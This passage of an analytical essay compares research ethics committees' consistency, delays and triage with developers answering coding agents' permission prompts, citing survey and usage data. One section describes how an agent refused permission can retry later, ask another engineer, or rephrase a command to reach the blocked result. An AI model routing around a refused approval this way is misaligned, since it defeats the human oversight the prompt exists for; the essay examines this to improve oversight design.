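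The committees agreed much more on other matters. None objected to collecting the data from electronic patient records. Ten disliked a sentence suggesting that babies might be at less risk inside the trial than outside it, but every committee that saw a reworded version accepted it. So the final split came from one question of principle rather than general confusion about the trial.

The result may not apply to all committees, though. The Health Research Authority invited 88, and 61 declined without giving a reason. The trial also compared two familiar treatments, so the result is weak evidence of how committees would judge a new drug.

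### Herbal medicine and sleep boxes

The Health Research Authority also runs its own comparisons, called shared ethical debates, in which up to about twenty committees assess an application that has already been through ethics review. Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes from two of these debates.

In one study, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for repeated urinary tract infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one. Ten committees commented on worsening infections or side effects. Five wanted evidence of approval from the drug regulator, although the researchers had worked to find a regulated supply of herbs. The minutes didn't show why some committees refused the study while others with similar worries asked for changes.

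In the other exercise, 20 committees considered a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who share a bed with their parents. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five refused, either on safety grounds or because the study would recruit vulnerable mothers. Other committees thought the research needed to include these mothers.

These splits are less dramatic than the one over the neonatal trial, because a provisional opinion isn't an approval. The committees also knew they were in an exercise and couldn't question the researchers, so some may have examined the application unusually closely and others hardly at all. Trace and Kolstoe think a conversation with the researchers would probably have changed the verdicts.

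### Measuring agreement on verdicts and reasons

A simple way to measure agreement is to count the pairs of committees that gave the same verdict. In the neonatal trial, the nine approving committees form 36 pairs and the three refusing committees form three, so 39 of the 66 possible pairs agree.

To measure agreement on reasons, Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments in each committee's minutes into themes, such as data protection or the use of a placebo. They called a theme a "top theme" if at least about half of the committees raised it. Each committee then got a score:

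consistency score = top themes the committee raised / all themes the committee raised

One committee reviewing the neonatal trial raised ten themes, of which six were top themes, so it scored 0.60. It was the only committee in the three exercises to score above 0.5. One committee reviewing the herbal medicine trial raised 35 themes, but only five were top themes, so it scored 0.14.

| Study | Verdicts | Pairs of committees that agreed | Average consistency score |
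|---|---|---|---|
| Neonatal trial | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 39 of 66 (59%) | 0.32 |
| Herbal medicine | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51 of 105 (49%) | 0.23 |
| Sleep boxes | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 115 of 190 (61%) | 0.35 |

About two thirds or more of the points a typical committee raised were therefore ones that most other committees didn't mention. Many were small, such as the wording of an information sheet. But if only one committee notices a serious danger, mentioning it also lowers that committee's score.

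A committee can score higher even when it misses more of the common concerns. In the sleep-box exercise, one committee raised 13 of the 14 top themes and 26 others, and scored 0.33. Another raised only seven of the top themes but scored 0.44, because it raised only nine others. The score also depends on the quality of the minutes, which Trace and Kolstoe found varied widely.

The table does not confirm the prediction that reviewers differ more in their reasons than in their verdicts, because verdict agreement (49% to 61%) and the consistency scores (all below 0.36) measure different things. Two committees choosing between two verdicts will often match by luck, which is less likely with reasons because there are many more of them. The sleep-box committees, for example, raised 87 themes between them.

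Agreement on a theme can be compared with agreement on verdicts by counting the pairs of committees that agree, but the result depends too heavily on the choice of theme to show which is higher overall. Thirteen of the 20 sleep-box committees commented on the use of vouchers as an incentive, so 99 of the 190 pairs (52%) agreed on whether to mention them, compared with 61% for verdicts. But if only one committee raises a theme, 90% of the pairs count as agreeing, because the other 19 committees all left it out.

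Trace and Kolstoe say that earlier studies found committees relatively consistent in their verdicts but often inconsistent in their reasons. The three committees that refused the neonatal trial for different reasons fit that pattern, as does Goldman and Katz's result on consent forms. The prediction is therefore plausible for committees, but testing it requires correcting for chance agreement, which these exercises don't do.

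### Random verdicts or a hard question?

A nine-to-three split could arise because committees are erratic, with each refusing a quarter of its applications more or less at random. In that case, a different three would have refused the neonatal trial in another month. But the committees may instead be consistent, and the same three would refuse the trial every time because they believe opt-out consent is wrong.

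Pairwise agreement can't distinguish between these explanations. If each committee refuses at random with probability 0.25, the expected share of agreeing pairs is

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

With only one case, the nine-to-three split alone determines how many pairs of committees agree. The actual figure of 59% is therefore consistent with both pure chance and steady committees.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More time or a second reviewer might help an erratic committee but would do little for one with a settled moral view, which needs guidance or an argument. The written reasons for all three refusals of the neonatal trial were about the same feature, which suggests that the trial raised a hard question. The minutes for the herbal medicine trial don't show whether the same was true there.

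In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues followed 18 applications that went to the same three committees in the English Midlands in 2004 and 2005. Each application was real for one committee and an unlabelled dummy for the other two, although members may sometimes have guessed which were dummies.

All three committees agreed on 11 of the 18 applications. On six others, two committees agreed and one didn't. For the last application, one committee refused it, one gave a provisional opinion, and one ruled that it was outside its remit.

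If the single favourable verdict counts as provisional, as it did in the paper's analysis, 41 of the 54 pairs of verdicts matched, or 76%. That sounds good, but provisional opinions were so common that the committees would have matched about 66% of the time by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Angell and colleagues got 0.286, which they call "slight". The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so 18 applications are too few to rule out either chance-level or fairly strong agreement.

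In one case, all three committees refused the same application. Overall, they refused one time in six, so if refusals had nothing to do with the application, all three would refuse the same one only once in 216 applications. This suggests that the committees were responding to something in that study. They may also have differed in strictness, because one refused five applications and the others refused two each.

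*Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) examined the 54 decision letters about these 18 applications. Informed consent was the most common problem, followed by scientific design and conduct. But a count of topics doesn't show whether two committees had the same objection to the same form.

A more direct test would give one committee the same application twice. None of these exercises did that, and members would probably remember the application. The test would be easy to run with permission prompts, because few developers remember the exact text of a command they approved or rejected last week.

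### What would other developers have said?

Most evidence about agents concerns what people say they would allow. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026. Half worked in Sweden, and 12 used Claude Code. The researchers turned the findings into survey questions, which they circulated through industry contacts and sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn. Of the 115 people who responded, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

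Respondents chose the positions they held from a list. The last column here applies the same pair count as for the committees.

| Position | Share of respondents who chose it | Pairs of respondents who match |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access than other requests | 98.1% | 96% |
| Would never let an agent delete files | 23.4% | 64% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% | 52% |
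| Would never grant root access, which gives full control of the machine | 56.1% | 50% |

Nearly all respondents are comfortable letting an agent read files, but two chosen at random are about as likely to disagree as to agree on whether root access is out of the question. A high overall agreement rate, driven mostly by easy requests like `npm test`, would hide this disagreement over requests that could do real damage.

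Reviewers' circumstances justify some of the differences in their answers. Of the respondents, 82.2% were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% when the agent's access was clearly limited. One interviewee relied on backups and on Git, which keeps old versions of files, to recover from mistakes. A reviewer with neither should be stricter about deletion. The same person can also reasonably give different answers on different days, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

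Other differences have less to do with the request. While 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Some people checked which file the prompt named, and others looked mainly at the command or the title. Two developers who read different parts of a prompt may both approve a routine request, but one could miss the detail that makes the next request dangerous. In addition, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker.

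All this makes it likely that developers would disagree about the same risky request, but it doesn't show how often. The respondents volunteered, and they had their own projects in mind. Someone who says they would "never" grant root access might grant it an hour before a deadline. The prediction about verdicts and reasons remains untested for agents. A direct test would put several developers in charge of the same project, tell them what the backups cover, show them all the same requests, repeat a few of those requests later, and record their reasons.

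### Trying another reviewer

Disagreement becomes more dangerous when an applicant can try again after a refusal. If each reviewer approves a request with probability *p*, then *n* reviewers will all refuse it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one approves is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance that one reviewer approves | At least one approval in 3 attempts | At least one approval in 10 attempts |
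|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 33% | 70% | 98% |
| 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Even if each reviewer correctly refuses a bad request 90% of the time, at least one of ten reviewers approached in turn will probably approve it. GAO's fake gel shows how this could happen, since one of the three commercial boards approved it and a real company would have needed only one approval.

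The formula assumes that reviewers decide independently, but applicants gain from a second attempt only when reviewers disagree about the same request. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of approving a particular bad request, three attempts give it an 88% chance of approval. If instead half of all bad requests are so obviously bad that every reviewer refuses them, and every reviewer mistakenly approves the other half, the average reviewer still approves 50% of bad requests, but trying again doesn't help.

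Resubmission can also correct a mistake. Gale and colleagues advise researchers whose applications are unjustifiably refused to try another committee and explain their approach in detail, which the Health Research Authority's guidance allows. If only one committee had reviewed the neonatal trial, and it was one of the three that refused, a second committee chosen at random from the other eleven would have had a nine-in-eleven chance of approving it.

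A review board that knows another board has refused an application can read the reasons and check whether the new application answers them. Without that information, it may repeat the first board's work and miss what the first board found. In 1998 the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that researchers and sponsors tell each board about any earlier review. Seachrist, reporting for BioWorld, explained that the purpose was to prevent "IRB shopping".

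Disclosure could also lead the second board to defer to the first, so that one committee's mistaken rejection of a good study would be repeated elsewhere. It was also unclear how much shopping went on. *Under scrutiny*, an article on the proposal, notes that the inspector general's evidence was anecdotal. The Food and Drug Administration announced in March 2002 that it was considering a disclosure rule, but withdrew the idea in January 2006.

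An agent can retry a refused request without finding another committee. It can ask the same developer an hour later, when she is tired, or get the same result with a command that looks different. Where several engineers run agents on shared code, one may approve what a colleague refused that morning. An agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone, since agents normally look for another way when one is blocked. The number of attempts can also be much larger. Even if each version of a dangerous request had only an independent 1% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 50 versions would be approved is 39%.

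Salerno and colleagues argue that tools should let people distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. Telling an agent not to open a password file is different from telling it not to do anything that requires the password. A developer who can only answer "no" to the command on the screen can't make that distinction, and the next prompt may not show that she refused something similar. Showing earlier refusals beside a new request would be equivalent to the inspector general's proposal. It would be easier for agents than for hospitals, because the software already has the record.

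### When disagreement is useful

More agreement isn't always better, because reviewers who approve everything are perfectly consistent. Angell and colleagues draw on earlier work that separates differences in moral judgment, which may be unavoidable or even desirable, from differences caused by carelessness, irrationality or conflicts of interest, and only the second kind clearly needs fixing.

Reviewers who notice different things can also catch more between them. Two people who each catch 60% of dangers will together catch 84% if they notice dangers independently, but only 60% if they always notice the same ones. In the herbal medicine exercise, no committee raised more than 37 of the 130 themes. Most of the remaining themes were administrative, but some might have improved the study.

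However, a normal applicant doesn't get all those views. One committee reviews the study, so its participants get only the protections that committee thinks of. Similarly, when a developer answers an agent's prompts alone, the only protection comes from what that developer notices. Variety among reviewers protects people only if somebody combines what they notice, for instance by sending a risky request to two of them and letting either one stop it. That would also stop more harmless work, since either reviewer could refuse for a bad reason.

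Disagreement can also reveal an unsettled question. If the neonatal trial had gone to a single committee, nobody would have learned that committees were divided over opt-out consent. Gale and colleagues wanted guidance on the subject and a searchable record of past decisions, but they preferred judging individual cases to a rigid rule from above. Similarly, if half of a company's developers allow an action that the other half would never permit, the company probably needs to set a policy, and its developers may know about risks or safeguards that the policy should take into account.

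## Delay: what waiting does to reviewers and applicants

A second reviewer may catch what the first one missed, but the applicant has to wait for both. Much of that wait can pass without anyone looking at the request. An English committee discusses a study for about 40 minutes, after members have spent hours reading, while the hospital in the kidney trial could wait 30 days for the outcome. Apart from the reading and discussion, nearly all the time is spent waiting.

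Committees find dangers only by examining applications, so they lose nothing by shortening the wait if they still read each application as thoroughly. If they read less thoroughly to clear a backlog, they may miss more dangers, even though they would report the same improvement in turnaround.

### Where the days go

*Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* describes a Thai committee with two panels that each met once a month for about three hours. Researchers whose studies needed a full meeting waited about 30 days for a first reply.

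A committee in Maputo timed each stage, and the results appear in *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)*. Approval took 56 days on average. Applications waited 16 days for their first meeting, and the committee took another 7 to send its comments. Researchers then took 36 days to reply, and the committee needed 3 more to approve. (The stages add up to more than 56 days, perhaps because some applications skipped one.)

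Monthly meetings could explain the first 16 days, even without a backlog. If a committee meets monthly, an application that arrives at a random time will wait about 15 days on average, even if nothing else is on the agenda. Weekly meetings would cut that to three or four days, and members could still read just as carefully. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, which covered 807 protocols, found shorter review times where committees met more often, though it also found slower processing where staff had heavy workloads.

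In Maputo, the longest stage was the one when researchers had the file. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) found a similar pattern in the United States, where it followed one study at 14 sites. The local researchers took 45 days on average to submit their applications, and the boards took 14 days to approve them. A researcher who complains about a two-month ethics review may be including weeks when she had the file herself. But the Maputo committee asked more than 90% of applicants for corrections or further information, so its requests started many of the delays on the researchers' side.

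### Why waits grow sharply near capacity

A backlog adds to the wait, and a simple model shows how quickly. One reviewer takes requests in order of arrival and can handle an average of *μ* (mu) an hour. Requests arrive at an average rate of *λ* (lambda) an hour. If arrivals are random and review times follow the usual textbook pattern, with many short reviews and a few long ones, the average request spends this many hours between arrival and answer:

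*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

For a reviewer who can handle 60 requests an hour, the formula gives these times:

| Requests arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time from arrival to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes |
| 58 | 97% | 30 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes |

The requests in the table take an average of one minute to examine. When arrivals rise 16%, from 50 to 58 an hour, the average request takes five times as long.

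This happens because requests come in bursts and lulls. The reviewer can't use a lull to work on requests that haven't arrived, and every burst leaves a line. At 50 requests an hour she has ten spare minutes an hour to clear it, at 58 she has two, and at 60 she has none and would never reliably catch up.

A reviewer near capacity is therefore strongly tempted to skim. If the reviewer with 58 requests an hour cut each review from 60 seconds to 50, she could handle 72 an hour. The average time to an answer would fall from 30 minutes to just over four, which everyone in the line would notice. In the attention model described earlier, with *τ* set at one minute, her catch rate would fall from 63% to 57%, but probably nobody would notice the missed dangers.

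The formula fits neither committees nor agents exactly. Committees review applications in batches, and agents usually stop until someone answers their request, so a developer running five agents that ask one question at a time never has more than five requests waiting. When she is slow to answer, the result is idle agents rather than a long line of requests, but she still has the same reason to answer faster.

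### Thirty-five boards and no objections

Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, measured how long different boards took to review the same paperwork. They sent two studies to a total of 35 boards, all but one in Germany. One study would screen children with pain for Fabry disease, an inherited disorder. The other would test a device for removing clots from stroke patients' blood vessels. European law limited reviews of new drug and device trials to 60 days but set no limit for studies like these.

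The median wait was 34 days for the children's study and 59 days for the stroke study. Individual boards took from 0 to 130 days. No board objected to either study, although one hadn't decided when the researchers put the stroke study on hold.

The long wait seems to have produced little more than light copy-editing. The boards asked for 65 changes to the consent documents, of which 23 concerned grammar or readability and only two concerned the risks of an intervention. Their comments on the protocols led to no amendments.

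But a board at each study's coordinating centre had already reviewed it. Those two boards took 57 and 122 days and asked for 19 and 15 changes, while no later board asked for more than ten. The later boards were reading corrected documents, so the results are better evidence of the value of repeating a review than of the value of the first one. For each study, two boards simply accepted an earlier board's decision.

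*Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* describes a similar case, a Canadian project to improve care at several hospitals. Every board eventually approved the project's protocol without changes, but the reviews added delay and cost.

### How much of the delay is wasted?

Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, counted time or money spent on review as a burden only if it didn't add to the protection of participants. This definition is better than treating every day before approval as a burden, as researchers often do, because it distinguishes a month when an application sits unread from a month in which the board discovers a dangerous dose.

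They found 52 studies with original data on the burden of review. The studies showed that some burden exists, but were too limited to estimate its size or serve as a basis for reform. The one exception was research at several sites, where review by several local boards is likely to be burdensome. The German results fit that exception well.

*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (Pearce, 2026) makes the much bolder claim that ethics delays cause far more deaths than they prevent, especially among people with fatal illnesses. Min-Fu Tsan replied that Pearce had no data showing that boards delay trials, and that a newer US rule requiring a single board for many multi-site studies had removed the problem of multiple reviews.

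In *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026), Pearce cites a median of 216 days from a study's first planning call to approval by a central board, and 784 days from a first submission to a regulator to the opening of a stroke trial site. Both figures cover much more than a board's work, and the 216 days include time before anyone applied. Pearce's better evidence is a "Real-Time IRB" study that cut turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. This suggests that most of the wait at that board was avoidable, so Tsan's objection fails there.

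The claim that review delays cause deaths needs more evidence. A delay causes deaths if the treatment works and the ethics board, rather than a contract or a drug shortage, is holding up the trial. If the treatment is harmful, the same delay may save lives. Comparing the deaths caused with the lives saved would require knowing how many dangerous studies boards stop, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

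### Sponsors go to faster boards

Companies that test drugs can shorten the wait by paying an independent board, one that doesn't belong to a hospital or university. In 1998, the HHS Office of Inspector General wrote that to commercial sponsors "time is money," and reported that independent boards took about 11 days on average to decide on a new study, compared with 37 days at the academic centres it visited.

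Much of the difference could come from less waiting. Independent boards paid their members and held several meetings a month, and one met four times a week. Some of their officials also said drug companies submitted carefully prepared protocols that needed little correction. An 11-day review could therefore be as thorough as a 37-day one, but the inspectors had no basis for judging how well the independent boards performed.

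The gap was still there in 2023, when two independent boards told GAO that final approval took about three weeks and two boards at research institutions said it took about 18 weeks. Some of the extra time may be useful, because university boards sometimes try to improve a study's design, and some universities also require a separate scientific review.

Independent boards' share of the US drug research in GAO's data rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Most of the experts GAO interviewed said these boards had been able to meet a growing demand for quick reviews, but speed wasn't the only reason for the growth. Federal agencies had encouraged and later required a single board for many multi-site studies, and the pandemic disrupted university research in the last two years of the data.

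Most of GAO's experts also worried that investor-owned boards, under pressure for profit or speed, might pay less attention to harm. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic organisation, repeated that concern in a policy brief. The worry is reasonable because a board that keeps its customers waiting can lose them, but there is little evidence about how often speed has reduced protection. Coast IRB approved GAO's fake gel, but two other commercial boards refused it.

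### The pandemic rush

During the COVID-19 pandemic, ethics committees had more applications to review and less time for each. Salamanca-Buentello, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Research ethics review during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed people who had chaired or served on committees in 48 countries. More than half said the number of applications had risen. Reviews that used to take three to eight weeks often took less than two, and some members had to finish reading within 24 hours. Yet 78% of respondents said their committees received no additional support.

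In poorer countries, 34% of respondents reported outside pressure to approve or reject particular studies, compared with 14% in richer countries. The most common complaint was pressure to rush studies through without examining them properly. One committee resisted its government over several projects, including a placebo-controlled vaccine trial planned when other vaccines were already in use.

The speed wasn't necessarily a bad sign. Wright, Aagaard and colleagues (2023), in *Preparing ethical review systems for emergencies*, summarised a World Health Organization meeting at which committees reported turnarounds of two to three days in Brazil and seven in South Africa. Committees met online and talked to researchers directly instead of exchanging letters, which shortens the wait without necessarily reducing scrutiny. Wright and colleagues concluded that ethics review doesn't have to delay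 urgent research.

But they also heard about burn-out and about hurried applications with vague plans for handling data. When a committee puts COVID-19 studies first, other studies wait longer, and one committee in the survey stopped reviewing them altogether. Even some pandemic research had to wait. *Addressing international research challenges in child and adolescent mental health* describes a group of related studies in which two sites started within a week of applying, while three studies waited more than two months for approval.

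Among respondents whose committees had changed existing procedures during the rush, only 24% said anyone had formally evaluated the changes, but a large majority wanted to keep many of them. Nearly half of all respondents came from Britain, so the survey isn't a fair sample of the world's committees. Still, it shows that a committee can easily adopt a faster procedure without learning whether it catches as many problems.

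### Improvements that nobody submits

Applicants who can't speed up a review may avoid it. *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines*, an interview study, describes a hospital that withdrew from an international trial because the trial was about to close by the time the ethics board approved it. The study also quotes the head of a research firm who could name at least three recent cases of foreign partners pulling out because review took so long.

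Review can also deter researchers from improving their studies. Snooks, Khanom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 252 people involved in British health services research for *Is bureaucracy being busted in research ethics and governance*. One explained that changing a single sentence on a leaflet meant submitting an amendment, so "you don't bother changing things even if it would improve the study". A rule meant to protect participants had left them with a worse leaflet, and no committee would have a record of the improvement because it was never submitted.

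Some researchers avoided whole projects. One respondent wrote, "We have avoided setting up studies, compromised on our sampling strategies", although they were writing about research governance, the wider set of permissions that hospitals require. Another pointed to a way around ethics review. In Britain, "research" needs ethics approval but a "service evaluation" doesn't, so researchers may be tempted to choose the label that avoids a review.

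The survey can't show how common any of this is, because Snooks and colleagues asked recipients to pass the questionnaire on and so couldn't calculate a response rate. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer. Of the 300 comments about the effects of delays, 121 concerned research ethics and the rest concerned hospital permissions or access to data. Respondents also praised the committees in some comments, and in 14 they said that ethics feedback had strengthened a study.

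### Half of Claude Code's command-line users have an allow rule

Avoiding review is riskier with agents, because when a developer turns off permission prompts, the commands still run unchecked. A researcher who gives up on a new leaflet to avoid review deprives participants of an improvement but doesn't expose them to anything unreviewed. Turning off prompts is closest to calling a research project a service evaluation, because that work also goes ahead without review.

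Anthropic published figures in August 2026 on how often Claude Code's users do this:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands (the commands an agent types) | 49.5% |
| Users who had bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with prompts off | 25% |

So avoidance is common, which is consistent with the prediction that delay causes it. But these figures don't show how often each person had been interrupted, so they can't confirm that delay is the cause.

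The 62% also combines very different choices. It would include both the developer with the login system, who chose "don't ask again" for `npm test`, and somebody who had turned off every prompt. The 25% counts sessions, not people, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. The share with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, but it includes anyone who has ever written such a rule, so it can rise as users gain experience without anyone becoming less patient.

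### Impatience, trust or sensible delegation?

A developer who permanently allows `npm test` is delegating sensibly. Turning off all prompts can also be sensible if the agent is working in a sandbox on files she has backed up.

The breadth of the allow rules makes this explanation less convincing. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program. Such a program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially the same as allowing everything. Together the two groups account for nearly all of the 49.5%. Some of these people may work in sandboxes, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

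Many may not have known how much they were allowing. A developer tired of approving the same Python script could write a rule for `python`, thinking only of that script. Her intention would be reasonable, but the rule would cover far more. An ethics committee would make a similar mistake if it exempted every study that uses a questionnaire, whatever the questionnaire asked.

Trust is another possible reason for turning off approval prompts. It made more than half of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues more willing to grant permission. Someone who has watched an agent behave well for months may turn off the prompts even if answering them takes no time.

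The most direct evidence of impatience in Anthropic's article is a customer's account. Gusto, a software company, says it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. This matches the prediction, but it is one company's account in an article promoting auto mode.

To separate these explanations, a company could randomly give some developers more harmless prompts than others and record who turned them off and when. If impatience is the main reason, developers with more prompts should turn them off sooner. If trust is the main reason, the agent's record should matter more than the number of prompts. If sensible delegation is the main reason, most of the developers who turn prompts off should have sandboxes and backups. Fewer prompts would help impatient developers, but would do little for those who trust the agent too much or don't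 understand what their rules allow.

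## Sending fewer decisions to human reviewers

In Turan's simulation, fewer dangerous actions got through when a guard program sent the reviewer about two thirds of the actions instead of all of them. Ethics committees have used similar triage for decades, sorting requests by risk so that only some get a full review. They have also cut their workload by checking some approved studies less often and by letting one committee decide for many hospitals.

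### Exempt, expedited and full review

*Resident Research in Emergency Medicine*, a primer for trainee doctors, describes three main levels of review that US boards use for new studies. A study with more than minimal risk goes to the full board. One with minimal risk can get expedited review by a single reviewer (Britain has a similar fast route called proportionate review). A study that only looks back through medical records may be exempt. According to the primer, the board should decide whether a study is exempt, since a researcher who wants to start has an incentive to call it exempt.

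The revised Common Rule moved more studies to lighter levels of review. It has eight exempt categories, though Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College's *Levels of IRB Review* warns that "exempt" studies may still need a limited check by the board. According to a Veterans Health Administration (VHA) summary, boards must now presume that any activity on the expedited list carries minimal risk, and a board that disagrees must give its reasons.

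The revised rule also ended annual review for many low-risk studies. SUNY Old Westbury's *Types of Review* says only full-board studies and some expedited ones still need it. This could remove a lot of work. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (Christian, Goldberg and colleagues, 2002) cites an estimate that US boards carried out 284,000 reviews a year in the 1990s, of which 116,000 were annual reviews, 105,000 initial reviews and 63,000 amendments.

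If boards were approving annual reports in the last minutes of a meeting, participants may lose little when the reports stop. Researchers must still report unexpected harm. But an annual report gave the board a second chance to notice that it had put a study at the wrong level, so the first sorting decision matters more without it.

### How accurately boards sort

In *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020) used the federal government's decision charts to work out the correct level of review for 313 approved protocols. They compared it with the level the board had used.

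| Level the board used | Protocols | Agreement with the charts | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% | 3 |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% | 7 |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% | 15 |

The three disagreements over full-board review must have been cases of too much review, because that is the highest level. Most of the errors among exempt studies were cases of too little review. Ten of the 60 exempt studies needed review, six by a single reviewer and four by the full board. The other five errors were presumably studies that fell outside the rules altogether and didn't even need an exemption. The seven disagreements over expedited studies could have been cases of either too much or too little review.

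The boards were therefore least accurate at the level where a mistake left a study without proper review. The sample of 60 is small, so the true share of exempt studies that needed review could be from about 9% to 28%.

The boards look better if we count only the studies that needed a full meeting. In this sample, 137 of those studies got one and between four and eleven didn't, so the boards missed about 3% to 7%. The earlier rate matters more to a participant in an exempt study, while this one matters more to someone deciding whether triage misses most of the serious risks.

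Hall and colleagues counted studies assigned the wrong level of review, not injuries, so it is possible that none of the ten studies hurt anyone. They still concluded that exempt protocols need more scrutiny, which would use up some of the time that exemption saves.

### One board for a hundred hospitals

The case for a single board is clearest in cancer research. Christian and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reported that the institute had about 160 large late-stage trials under way each year, each at roughly 100 sites on average. Local boards therefore did at least 16,000 initial and annual reviews of the same 160 trials, plus an estimated 20,000 reviews of amendments.

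In 2001 the institute set up a central board of 16 members, including cancer doctors, nurses, ethicists and patient advocates. It considered only two or three new protocols a month. A local board could then do a "facilitated review". Its chair or a small subcommittee read the central board's papers and either accepted the decision or sent the trial to a full local meeting. Local boards could add restrictions but couldn't remove protections.

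At first, local boards mostly chose the full meeting. By March 2002, they had done 25 full reviews and 15 facilitated ones. Christian and colleagues warned that if this continued, the central board would just be another layer of review.

*Leading the way* (Massett and Hampp, 2017) reports that adoption of the central board had stalled at about 45% of sites by 2011. In 2013 the institute made the central board the only ethics board for sites that joined, with no local review. By 2017, 81% of the institutions in its network had joined or were joining, and more than half of the rest had enrolled no patients since 2013.

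### Time and money

Todd Wagner, a health economist, led the main study of costs, presented in *Central Institutional Review Board (CIRB)* (Mooney, Goldberg and Wagner, 2009). His team asked research staff and board offices, at sites that did and didn't use the central board, about the adult cancer trial each had most recently approved. The central board was still using the older arrangement of facilitated local review.

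Sites using the central board got approval 34 days sooner, counted from when their staff started the paperwork. Their research staff spent 6.1 fewer hours on each initial review, and the total saving was $717 per review. There was no significant difference for annual reviews or amendments.

The central board cost about $160,000 a month to run, and its 148 initial reviews a month at local sites saved about $106,000, or $717 each. It therefore lost roughly $55,000 a month and would have needed about 223 reviews a month to break even. NIH's *Centralized Review Process Markedly Expedites Approval of Cancer Clinical Trials* (2009) says the board could save money if more sites joined, and notes that the calculation leaves out any benefit from getting treatments to patients sooner.

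The figures for days, hours and savings per review are based on what staff remembered, and only 42% of the boards replied. Sites also chose whether to join, so those that did may already have been better organised.

A bigger problem is that the 34 days were saved in local review, while part of the wait had moved to the central board, where the survey didn't measure it. In 2007 the central board took a median of 157 days to approve a trial, and under the procedure of the time no hospital could start until the board had finished, even if the hospital didn't use it.

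The institute then fixed much of this. From May 2009, the central board worked in parallel with the institute's own approval process, under agreed deadlines, and the trial's lead doctor and statistician were available at the meeting to answer questions. The median for the first nine trials was 45 days. In its last seven decisions, the central board demanded changes only to consent forms, not to the protocol. It may have settled everything else in those conversations, or it may have been asking for less.

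The later arrangement produced a clearer gain on amendments. When eight cancer trials made major changes, local boards took an average of 18 to 73 days, depending on the trial, to let their sites reopen. Massett and Hampp say that sites under the central board can put such a change into effect within 24 to 48 hours. This compares what central sites can do with what local boards did, so it slightly favors the central board. But participants don't benefit from a safety change until it is approved, so faster review may protect them directly.

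### Where the work went

Local boards used to know things that a national board doesn't, such as state law, which languages a hospital's patients speak, and whether a doctor has a financial interest in the drug. The national board collects this information on worksheets. Each institution and each lead researcher fills one in every year, and there is another for every study.

In 2016 the central board's help desk received 6,819 requests, half of them about this local information. The average time to resolve a request rose from 2.2 days in 2013 to 5.8 days in 2016.

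Universities also have to keep track of outside review boards. Emory University had mainly dealt with its own boards, but David Wynes of Emory told IRB Advisor (2016) that the new NIH policy could leave it dealing with 20 to 100 outside ones.

A single ethics board also can't shorten delays in other parts of the approval process. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* describes a study at 48 veterans' hospitals where approval at first took a median of 255 days. The hospitals' research committees took most of that time, and the ethics boards needed only another two to four weeks. The median fell to 94 days after the study team hired one experienced person to manage the applications.

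### Uniform decisions and shared mistakes

A single board would give one answer everywhere on a trial like the one for premature babies, which split twelve English committees nine to three, but that answer could still be wrong.

Suppose a dangerous trial is planned for 100 hospitals, and any board has a 60% chance of stopping it. With separate boards, about 40 hospitals run the trial. With a single board, there is a 60% chance that no hospital runs it and a 40% chance that all 100 do. The average is 40 hospitals either way, so the single board protects more people on average only if it is more likely to stop the trial than the local boards it replaces.

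The central cancer board may have been better. Its members were specialists, and in 2016 its board for late-stage adult trials handled 18 new studies, 128 annual reviews and 14 amendments at two meetings a month. If the full board reviewed all of these, it handled about seven items per meeting, compared with an average of 91 on the 1990s agendas. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* also mentions Jerry Menikoff's argument that when many boards review the same trial, each may feel less responsible for it. But separate boards also have an advantage, because one that spots a flaw can warn the rest.

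The cost study and the later review by Massett and Hampp measured time, effort, money, uptake and satisfaction. Learning whether the central board or local boards catch more flaws would require sending the same flawed protocol to both, which neither did.

### What US rules require now

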